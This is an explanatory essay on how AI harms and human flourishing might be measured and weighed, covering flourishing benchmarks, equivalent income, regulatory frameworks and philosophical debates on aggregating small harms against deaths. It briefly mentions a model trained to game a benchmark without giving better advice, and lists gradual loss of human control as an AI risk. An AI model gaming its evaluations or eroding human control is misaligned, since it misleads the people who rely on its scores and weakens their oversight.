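The Human Development Index uses a geometric mean with equal weights for health, education and income. The expert group calls equal weighting transparent but essentially arbitrary. The alternatives it describes also have problems. Statistical techniques can derive weights from patterns in the data, but they hide the value judgements. Panels of experts or citizens make those judgements openly, but the result depends on who takes part and how organisers word the questions.

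The group discussed two possible headline numbers without endorsing either. One adjusts household income for inequality. The other also lowers the figure when a country falls short of a benchmark for health, environmental quality or some other good. The second could miss harm from AI in a country well above a benchmark, because conditions there could get much worse before the score fell. A World Economic Forum article (2026) proposes a different number, which combines an improved version of GDP with an index of household living standards.

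A headline number would help the new measures compete with GDP for attention. Tsuyuki-Tomlinson (2026) argues in *Towards A New Compass of Progress* that alternatives to GDP have had little influence partly because there are so many of them. The article also suggests that job losses from AI could give governments a reason to adopt wellbeing targets.

### Benchmarks for flourishing

AI researchers face the same choices when they score models on how well they support human flourishing. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Elizabeth Hilliard and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions covering seven areas: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances, and faith and spirituality. Other language models grade many of the answers. The best of 28 models scored 72 out of 100, and models did worst on faith, character and meaning.

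The benchmark combines the seven scores with a geometric mean to reward balance, but the penalty for one weak area is small. A model that scores 80 in six areas and 35 in the seventh would get 71 overall, compared with 74 under an arithmetic mean. The choice of areas probably matters more. Faith counts as much as health, a weighting that many secular users would reject even though many religious users would welcome it.

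ImpactBench (2026) is much more detailed, scoring ten models on 809 metrics. Its rankings changed with the weights given to the metrics. Weighting every metric equally would give an area with 80 metrics ten times the influence of an area with eight, so equal weights would not be neutral. A buyer or regulator could reasonably trust a ranking only if it held under a wide range of weights.

The biggest limitation of both benchmarks is that they score simulated behaviour instead of tracking how people's lives change. A benchmark that graded messages for empathy would have ranked the chatbot Sam first in the University of British Columbia trial, even though only texting a person made students less lonely.

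Benchmarks are still useful for detecting bad advice before a product is released. They are cheap to run and can test thousands of conversations, while a trial with real users takes weeks or months. But a developer who optimised a model for the benchmark could also teach it to get high scores without giving better advice, which is another case of Goodhart's law.

### Letting people set the weights

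Using people's own preferences is one way to avoid imposing an expert's weights. Suppose a woman earns £30,000 and is in poor health, but would be equally content with £20,000 and good health. Her equivalent income is £20,000.

Fleurbaey gives a general formula for this. With one non-monetary good, and with income measured on a logarithmic scale, it becomes:

**equivalent income = income × exp(w × (actual level − reference level))**

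Here w is how much the person cares about the good compared with income. Suppose Ana earns £30,000 and has a w of 1 for social contact, while Ben earns £28,000 and has a w of 0.2. Both start with a contact level of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An AI product then raises both incomes by 5% but lowers contact to 0.4. Ana's equivalent income falls by 5% while Ben's rises by 3%, because she cares more about social contact relative to income. Using a single price for loneliness would leave out this difference.

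The drawback is that the analyst has to choose the reference level, and that choice can change who counts as worse off. Before the AI product arrives, Ana is worse off at a reference level of 1, with an equivalent income of about £18,200 to Ben's £25,300, but Ben is worse off at 0.5, with £28,000 to Ana's £30,000. Fleurbaey recommends a good or normal level, but people may disagree about what is normal, especially if AI changes it. If everyone has the same preferences, the choice doesn't affect who is worse off, because a new reference level changes every equivalent income by the same proportion.

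Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues (2014) developed another method in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*. They listed 136 aspects of wellbeing and asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of hypothetical situations. If people are evenly split between gaining one point of health and two points of entertainment, a point of health should have twice the weight of a point of entertainment. The change in overall wellbeing is the sum of the changes in each aspect, each multiplied by its weight.

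Happiness, life satisfaction and health received high weights, but so did family, security, values and freedom, which surveys measure less often. In an article for the IMF (2021), members of the team recommend using a broad index of this kind alongside GDP, and warn that life satisfaction alone can also mislead.

These choices are hypothetical, and people may claim to value morality more than their behaviour suggests. Many aspects also overlap, so an index that includes both a person's happiness and how often they feel sad could count the same loss twice. The weights apply to small changes, so they may be a poor guide to a future in which AI transforms work and family life. Average weights can also underrepresent a minority who care intensely about, for example, religious freedom.

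Both methods have the problem of adaptive preferences. If Ben gives company a low weight because he has been isolated for years, an analyst who respects his preferences will treat further isolation as a minor harm. Evidence that people can want a chatbot more while liking it less is another reason for caution about relying on preferences.

### What a regulator would do differently

Carnegie UK, a foundation that campaigns for broader measures of progress, proposes a framework for AI in *Governing AI for Collective Wellbeing* (2026). The foundation divides collective wellbeing into social, economic, environmental and democratic parts and treats them as equally important.

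Post-growth economists add ecological limits. In *Post-growth*, Giorgos Kallis, Jason Hickel and colleagues (2025) argue that rich countries should aim for wellbeing within planetary boundaries instead of further GDP growth. These boundaries are estimates of how far people can alter the climate, ecosystems and other natural systems before the risk of severe damage becomes high. Katherine Richardson and colleagues (2023) estimated that humanity had crossed six of the nine boundaries.

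The UN's experts do not go this far. Their co-chair, Kaushik Basu, says that moving beyond GDP does not mean giving up on growth (United Nations, 2026). But they too report emissions and biodiversity separately, so that ecological damage stays visible even when wealth grows.

Suppose a company wants to launch an AI assistant that needs a new 100-megawatt data centre. The assistant would save users time but make them slightly lonelier. If the data centre ran constantly on electricity that produces 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it would emit about 350,000 tonnes a year.

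With the UN dashboard, the regulator would monitor loneliness, jobs and emissions but have no rule for deciding whether to approve the project. With a single index, it would approve the project if the total rose. At $190 per tonne, the value the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted in 2023, the emissions would count as a loss of about $67 million a year, which the benefits of a popular assistant could easily outweigh.

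A regulator using Carnegie UK's four parts would look for serious damage in each. It might require the company to show that users and local residents could influence how the system worked, even if they were satisfied with it. But treating the parts as equally important does not settle how to trade one off against another. If the project helped the economy and harmed social life by similar amounts, the regulator would still have to choose between them, or set a minimum standard for each part, as Nussbaum does for capabilities.

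A post-growth regulator would start with the country's emissions budget. If another 350,000 tonnes would exceed it, the company would have to use cleaner power or wait until emissions fell elsewhere, however much users valued the assistant. The regulator might also ask whether people needed the service at all.

A fixed limit makes sense when crossing it could cause irreversible damage, but limiting each project separately is inefficient. If an enforceable cap already covered the whole economy, emissions from a new data centre would have to be offset by cuts elsewhere, so a separate carbon rule for AI would achieve little. Limits also have to be divided among countries. Pakistan argued at the UN that environmental indicators should not hold back countries that contributed least to global emissions, and the same argument applies to a poor country that wants its first large data centre.

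Fleurbaey would give the regulator several indices, each reflecting a different view of a good society. A utilitarian index might add up life satisfaction, while an egalitarian one would concentrate on the worst-off. A simple libertarian index would divide each person's income after taxes and benefits by their income before them. In the earlier example of an AI that made one person rich, that person would score 0.69 after paying 90 of their 290 in tax, while someone who earned 90 and received 10 would score 1.11, so the richest person would count as the worst-off.

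If the indices supported the same decision about the AI assistant, the regulator could act without first deciding which view was right. Otherwise, it could tell the public which view it had followed and who would lose as a result.

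## Where the measures agree and where they conflict

The measures support the same decision more often for some kinds of harm than for others. The table applies the four families of measure to six AI risks.

| Risk | GDP | Subjective wellbeing | Capabilities | Safety metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty incident | Serious only if very large; 60 deaths barely register | Serious: each death loses decades of satisfaction | Serious: victims lose every opportunity | Serious once deaths pass the threshold |
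| Extinction | Serious, but fast growth can outweigh a high risk | Serious: everyone's wellbeing ends | Serious: everyone loses every opportunity | Serious, but a threshold treats it like 51 deaths |
| Loneliness from chatbots | Not serious: mood isn't output | Possibly serious: tiny losses, large total | Serious only if people lose real chances of friendship | Not serious: no mass casualties |
| Wrongful automated decisions | Not serious: repayments only move money | Serious for victims, invisible in the national average | Serious: families lose homes, work and a fair hearing | Not serious: no single deadly incident |
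| Job loss | Not serious if output rises | Serious: satisfaction falls by more than lost pay explains | Serious: people lose access to work | Not serious: lost wages aren't property damage |
| Gradual loss of human control | Not serious: output may soar | Not serious while people stay satisfied | Serious, if indicators capture real influence | Not serious until people die |

Sudden mass death, including extinction, would be terrible by every measure, because people who die lose everything that any of the measures counts. But the measures differ on how much risk of extinction to accept. In Jones's model with growth of 10% a year, the highest acceptable annual risk is 10% for an official who counts only output, 1.7% for one who uses Jones's value of life, and 0.27% for one who uses Layard and colleagues' income effect.

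The measures conflict on the other rows for several reasons. Output can grow while people lose their jobs or their influence. Severe harm to a small minority, such as the wronged Dutch parents, barely changes a national average. Chatbots may make each user so slightly lonelier that none has much to complain about, yet the total loneliness could be enormous.

Nearly every row counts as serious under the capability measure, but that is only weak evidence that it is the best measure. A regulator with a small staff also needs to know which problems to address first.

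### Can many small harms outweigh a death?

Some conflicts remain even when everyone uses the same measure. In the invented example at the start, harm A kills 60 people and harm B lowers the life satisfaction of 10 million people by 0.05 points for a year. Suppose a chatbot causes B. The loss is 16,800 WELLBYs from A and 500,000 from B, so a regulator who compares the totals will choose to prevent B and let 60 people die.

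The philosopher Thomas Scanlon gave a well-known example against this kind of addition in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Electrical equipment has fallen on a man in a television station's transmitter room, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. The match will end in an hour, and his injury won't get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, joked that some Harvard philosophers might do so, but doubted that most people share the intuition.

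Under Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People object as individuals, so the rescuers must compare the man's complaint with each viewer's separately. A viewer can complain only about missing 15 minutes of football. Nobody experiences the combined disappointment of all the viewers, so nobody has a complaint as strong as the man's. By the same reasoning, the regulator should prevent the 60 deaths, because each person who died would lose 280 WELLBYs and no chatbot user loses more than 0.05.

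But comparing people one at a time works badly when the harms are similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from John Taurek in which a lifeguard can save either five swimmers on one rock or one swimmer on another. All six have the same complaint about being left to drown, which suggests the lifeguard should toss a coin. Contractualists can reply that the lone swimmer's claim cancels out the claim of one of the five, leaving four claims unopposed.

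That reply doesn't work when the harms are only nearly equal. In an example based on Derek Parfit's work, either one person suffers agony for 100 years, or a million people each suffer it for 100 years minus a day. The one person has the strongest individual complaint, so the million would have to suffer.

*Comparing Harms* (Norcross, 1997) defends full aggregation, the view that enough small harms can outweigh any large one. One death seems less bad than some large number of severe mutilations, which seem less bad than an even larger number of slightly lesser injuries, and so on down through broken ankles and sprains to mild headaches. If every step is right, one death is less bad than some vast number of headaches.

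Someone could reject one of the steps, but rejecting the first, the most tempting one, would mean that one death is worse than the mutilation of everyone else in the universe. The alternative is to deny that the steps add up, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Norcross imagines a driver choosing between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If the steps don't add up, every option could be worse than one of the others, leaving the driver with no acceptable choice.

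Norcross also argues that we already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives each year, but few people think the government has a duty to impose one. Some of the victims are children or pedestrians, and others die from air pollution without going near a road, so we can't defend faster roads only by saying that drivers benefit from them and accept the danger.

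This is good evidence that most people accept some trade between lives and convenience. But higher speed limits slightly increase the risk for many people, whereas Scanlon's example has one particular victim who is already suffering.

### Counting only comparable harms

Limited aggregation is a compromise between these views. It adds up smaller harms only if each is close enough in seriousness to the largest harm on the other side.

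Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes a test for this. A person's claim counts against a stranger's life if she would be morally allowed to protect herself instead of saving the stranger. She doesn't have to become paraplegic to save a stranger, so preventing enough cases of paraplegia can take priority over saving one life. But she can't let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, explains that this might be the right test because people can't demand help at someone else's expense if they would have had a duty to give up that help themselves.

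Voorhoeve cites a survey of 532 people in which 64% thought that paraplegia could outweigh a death but headaches could not. Another 31% thought neither could, and 4% thought both could. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public thinks. The majority view still has defenders, including Mann (2026), whose thesis answers several objections to it.

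Under limited aggregation, the regulator should prevent the 60 deaths if each chatbot user loses 0.05 points. Anyone would have a duty to accept such a small loss to save a life, so the 500,000 WELLBYs don't count, and wouldn't even if the chatbot had a billion users.

Job losses and wrongful benefit decisions can be added together and weighed against deaths, because people probably don't have to give up a career or a home to save a stranger. If each person loses 0.7 points of life satisfaction, 24,000 people unemployed for a year would lose as many WELLBYs as the 60 people who died.

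The regulator also needs to know how a loss is distributed. An average fall of 0.05 points could mean that 250,000 people lose 2 points each and the other 9.75 million lose nothing. Few people would have a duty to accept a loss of 2 points to save a stranger's life. The chatbot's harm would then count in full and outweigh the deaths, even though the average fall would be the same if everyone lost 0.05 points.

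### Does limited aggregation contradict itself?

The philosopher Joe Horton argued in 2018 that limited aggregation leads to contradictions. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* illustrates the problem with a hospital that can treat only one of two wards. In ward A, one person will die. In ward B, 1,000 people will each lose a finger. Losing a finger is too minor a harm to weigh against a death, so ward A takes priority. Then 105 more people arrive, each about to lose a limb, with 100 in ward A and five in ward B.

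Losing a limb is serious enough to be weighed against losing a life. Some versions of limited aggregation therefore let ward B's five lost limbs outweigh ward A's one death, and ward B's 1,000 lost fingers outweigh ward A's 100 lost limbs. The hospital would switch to ward B even though ward A had gained 20 times as many new patients as ward B. Hart agrees that this is absurd and rejects those versions.

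The remaining versions have a different problem. Suppose the hospital saves five limbs instead of one life and, in a separate decision, saves 1,000 fingers instead of preventing 100 cases of paraplegia. If it then merges the wards, so that it must either save the limbs and fingers or prevent the death and the paraplegia, these versions imply that it should reverse both decisions. Hart replies that claims can affect one another, much as footballers do when their team wins even though each of them is weaker than his opponent. In the merged wards, the fingers no longer count because someone's life is at stake.

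This may save the theory, but a regulator would find it awkward. A chatbot's small harms could count or not depending on whether legislators considered them in the same bill as a deadly risk or in a separate one. A politician who controlled the agenda could influence the outcome by combining or splitting bills.

Limited aggregation can also make a ranking depend on an option that nobody will choose. Lazar describes a choice between saving one life, many legs and a much larger number of fingers. If saving the life is an option, fingers don't count and the legs take priority. If it isn't, the fingers may take priority. John Halstead objects that, on this view, rescuers should pay to find out whether they could also save a life, even if they already know they wouldn't save it. Lazar's own version avoids this result, but some of its rankings still change when an option disappears.

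### Small risks to many people

AI regulators mostly deal with risks, which are harder for limited aggregation to handle than deaths that are certain. *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) starts from two common judgements. The first is that one person dying is better than five million people each facing a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill five on average. The second is that five million people facing that risk is better than five million people having a moderate headache for 24 hours. Together, these imply that one death is better than five million such headaches.

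Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, makes a related argument about repeated choices. To cure a headache, most people would accept a tiny risk of killing someone. But anyone who keeps taking that risk will probably kill someone eventually, and the only benefit will be cured headaches.

Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that a series of choices can be wrong even when each is permissible. Nobody has to give up a tiny fraction of a cent so that a stranger can gain a dollar. But someone who refused enough times to save a dollar would deny a dollar to each of an enormous number of people. This reply suits individuals, who usually face one choice at a time. When a regulator approves a product for a billion users, it makes the whole series of choices at once and can predict that some people will die.

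Lazar therefore looks for a rule that allows a long series of tiny risks for small benefits, even when someone is almost certain to die. One example is planting trees beside a highway for their looks, although a driver will eventually hit one. Under such a rule, small benefits still can't outweigh a high risk of death for one person.

This can reverse the conclusion about the 60 deaths. Suppose nobody knows whom harm A will kill, and everyone in a country of 10 million is equally at risk. Each person has a 6-in-a-million chance of dying, an expected loss of about 0.0017 WELLBYs. The same person would lose 0.05 WELLBYs to the chatbot, about 30 times as much. On these figures, every individual is better off if the regulator stops the chatbot, so the regulator doesn't have to add up losses across people.

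Philosophers call this an ex ante judgement because it uses people's prospects before the event. An ex post judgement uses the outcome, in which 60 people die, whoever they are. Steuwer argues in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues* that ex post versions of limited aggregation face their own dilemma when outcomes are uncertain.

The ex ante argument is convincing only if the people at risk are also the people who benefit. If an AI-assisted attack were likely to hit one city, its residents could object that they were facing most of the danger to keep everyone else slightly happier. Patients whose lives depended on one faulty hospital system would have an even stronger objection.

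*Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) applies limited aggregation to AI catastrophe. A philanthropist can either treat ten patients who would otherwise die or fund AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that kills all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives on average, but it improves each person's chance of survival by only one in two million. People have a duty to accept a risk that small to save a stranger, for example by crossing a road to help a choking child. Curran concludes that the claims of the 100 million don't count and that the philanthropist should treat the patients. Curran reaches the same verdict ex post, because the research would almost certainly save nobody.

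This result depends on how small the risk is. Shulman and Thornley estimate that Americans have about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster over the next decade, about ten times their risk of dying in a car accident. People don't clearly have a duty to accept a 1% risk of death to save a stranger, so each American would have a claim that counted in favor of a policy that removed most of that danger.

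A government seems to have little reason to ignore reductions in risk below some minimum size. A thousand safety programmes could each reduce risk by less than that minimum but together prevent a likely catastrophe.

### Deciding without one agreed measure

A regulator may have to act before anyone settles these disputes. Suppose it can fix only one of two systems this year. The first, a benefits system like the Dutch one, has wrongly pursued 40,000 parents, and each loses £10,000 in earnings and 2 points of life satisfaction. The second is the chatbot that lowers the life satisfaction of 10 million people by 0.05 points each.

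| Measure | Loss from the benefits system | Loss from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | £400 million | None |
| Subjective wellbeing | 80,000 WELLBYs | 500,000 WELLBYs |
| Capabilities | 40,000 parents below a minimum standard | Nobody below a minimum standard |
| Safety metrics | No mass-casualty incident | No mass-casualty incident |

The regulator could rank one option above another only when no measure ranks them in the opposite order. This produces a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of options unranked. *Reason and Justice* (Sen, 2016) distinguishes an optimal choice, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a maximal one, which no alternative ranks above. In Sen's example, a man can prevent terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing 1,000 people elsewhere, but not both. He may have no good reason to rank either above the other, but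 he can still reasonably choose one.

Here, fixing the benefits system ranks higher on GDP and capabilities, while fixing the chatbot ranks higher on subjective wellbeing. The partial ordering doesn't rank one fix above the other, but it ranks both above doing nothing, because each is better than doing nothing on at least one measure and worse on none. Sen warns against inaction in such cases with the example of Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't tell which was better.

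Under a stricter rule, the regulator would act only on harms that are serious on every measure. It would then wrongly ignore both systems, because neither kills anyone. Even Sen's version offers less guidance when reducing a harm makes another measure worse. If redesigning the chatbot lowered GDP slightly, the measures would conflict, and doing nothing would become acceptable.

**Setting floors.** The regulator could set a minimum standard for everyone, as Nussbaum does, and maximise total wellbeing only once everyone had reached it. Under this rule, it would fix the benefits system. American safety standards already give safety special priority, often requiring more precaution than a comparison of costs and benefits would support, as Keating notes in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*. Keating defends these standards on grounds of autonomy, because serious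 injuries prevent people from pursuing a wide range of aims.

Strict floors can lead to bad decisions when the last few people are very expensive to help. If the regulator had resolved all but ten of the 40,000 cases, and resolving those ten would use up a year's budget, it would still have to put them ahead of 10 million chatbot users. Floors also don't settle which harm to address first when both push people below the minimum, such as when the regulator must choose between families losing their homes and workers losing their careers. Giving people below the floor extra but limited weight would avoid both problems, but the regulator would then have to choose the weight.

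William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that someone unsure which moral theory is right should consider how likely each one is to be right and how much is at stake if it is. A regulator could weight measures of flourishing in a similar way, with, for example, 40% confidence in subjective wellbeing, 30% in capabilities, 20% in safety metrics and 10% in GDP.

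Pounds, WELLBYs and parents have no common unit, so the regulator scores doing nothing as 0 and each measure's preferred option as 1. Safety metrics give both options 0. The chatbot's score is 0.40. Fixing the benefits system prevents 16% as many lost WELLBYs as fixing the chatbot, so its score is:

**0.10 + 0.30 + (0.40 × 0.16) = 0.46**

The regulator should fix the benefits system. But if it moved 5 percentage points of confidence from capabilities to subjective wellbeing, the chatbot would score higher, 0.45 to 0.42, and few people could say whether their confidence in a measure was 40% or 45%.

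Scoring every measure from 0 to 1 also gives a measure the same influence whether the losses it records are trivial or catastrophic. Without this rescaling, the view that assigns the largest numbers can outweigh all the others. A regulator with 1% confidence that the lives of trillions of future people should count equally might have to put a tiny risk of extinction ahead of every other harm in the table. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call this problem fanaticism.

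Governments mostly assign different harms to different institutions. A data protection authority could investigate the benefits system while a consumer protection agency investigated the chatbot, each using a measure that suited its task. This works well unless no institution is clearly responsible for a harm. The Dutch data protection authority punished the misuse of nationality data, but the families' largest losses came from the repayment rule. Gradual loss of human control doesn't clearly belong to any existing agency. Governments also have to divide money between the institutions, which they can't do well without comparing the harms.

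### Who should choose?

Each of these methods still requires someone to choose a floor, a weight or a budget. Experts can estimate how much a harm affects each measure, but they can't use that expertise to decide how much satisfaction is worth a lost home. The UN's experts could not settle such trade-offs either.

Surveys can show what the public wants to protect. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) surveyed 2,911 UK adults in December 2025. About half (51%) were extremely concerned about deepfakes, and at least a third about privacy, children's safety and nuclear risk. Of those surveyed, 74% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 59% were worried about its effect on mental wellbeing and 57% about its effect on personal freedom. They found lost privacy and the replacement of low-paid jobs both worrying and likely, while AI-enabled bioweapons frightened them but seemed less likely.

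No single measure in the table covers all these worries. Safety metrics suit the risk from bioweapons but miss job losses. Life satisfaction could reflect anxiety but might miss a loss of privacy that people never discovered.

The answers are less useful for setting priorities, because respondents could say they were very worried about everything. When Stone asked people to choose between safety and economic opportunity, clear majorities favoured regulation on four of six issues. But the two sides were only seven points apart on whether the National Health Service should share patient data with technology companies to improve services. Respondents were not asked whether dozens of deaths were worse than a slight loss of satisfaction for millions. A citizens' assembly could give a representative group the time and evidence to consider that question.

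Legislatures have the best claim to make the final choice, since voters can remove their members. Stone found that 85% of people wanted stronger AI laws but 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI. Elected politicians can also neglect unpopular minorities, as Dutch politicians did when they demanded tougher action on benefit fraud. It therefore makes sense for legislatures to set floors and weights openly, and for courts to enforce the floors even when a majority would prefer to ignore them.

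Some philosophers argue for limits on what even an elected legislature may do. John Rawls argued that, on fundamental political questions, citizens should justify the use of state power with reasons that others can reasonably accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. This idea of public reason favours protecting life and health, which almost everyone needs. It counts against a measure that gives faith a fixed weight, because many citizens would reject the reason for that weight.

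Shulman and Thornley's case for preventing catastrophes fits this idea, because it appeals to citizens' interest in staying alive. They expect a policy based on that interest to reduce existential risk almost as much as one based on concern for future generations. Those who care more about the distant future can try to persuade voters to pay for extra measures, such as refuges that would help civilisation recover from a catastrophe.

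Citizens can use public reason to exclude some measures, but not to choose between the rest. They can all accept health, income, friendship and political influence as good reasons for a law and still disagree about which matters most. Sen raises a related doubt about Rawls's theory of justice, that even impartial people who didn't know their own place in society might not agree on a single set of principles.

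The reasons citizens accept also change. Stone cites a separate series of surveys in which UK support for AI regulation rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024–25. A legislature that chose a measure of flourishing now would therefore have good reason to review it every few years, especially for harms such as gradual loss of control, which many voters may not have considered yet.
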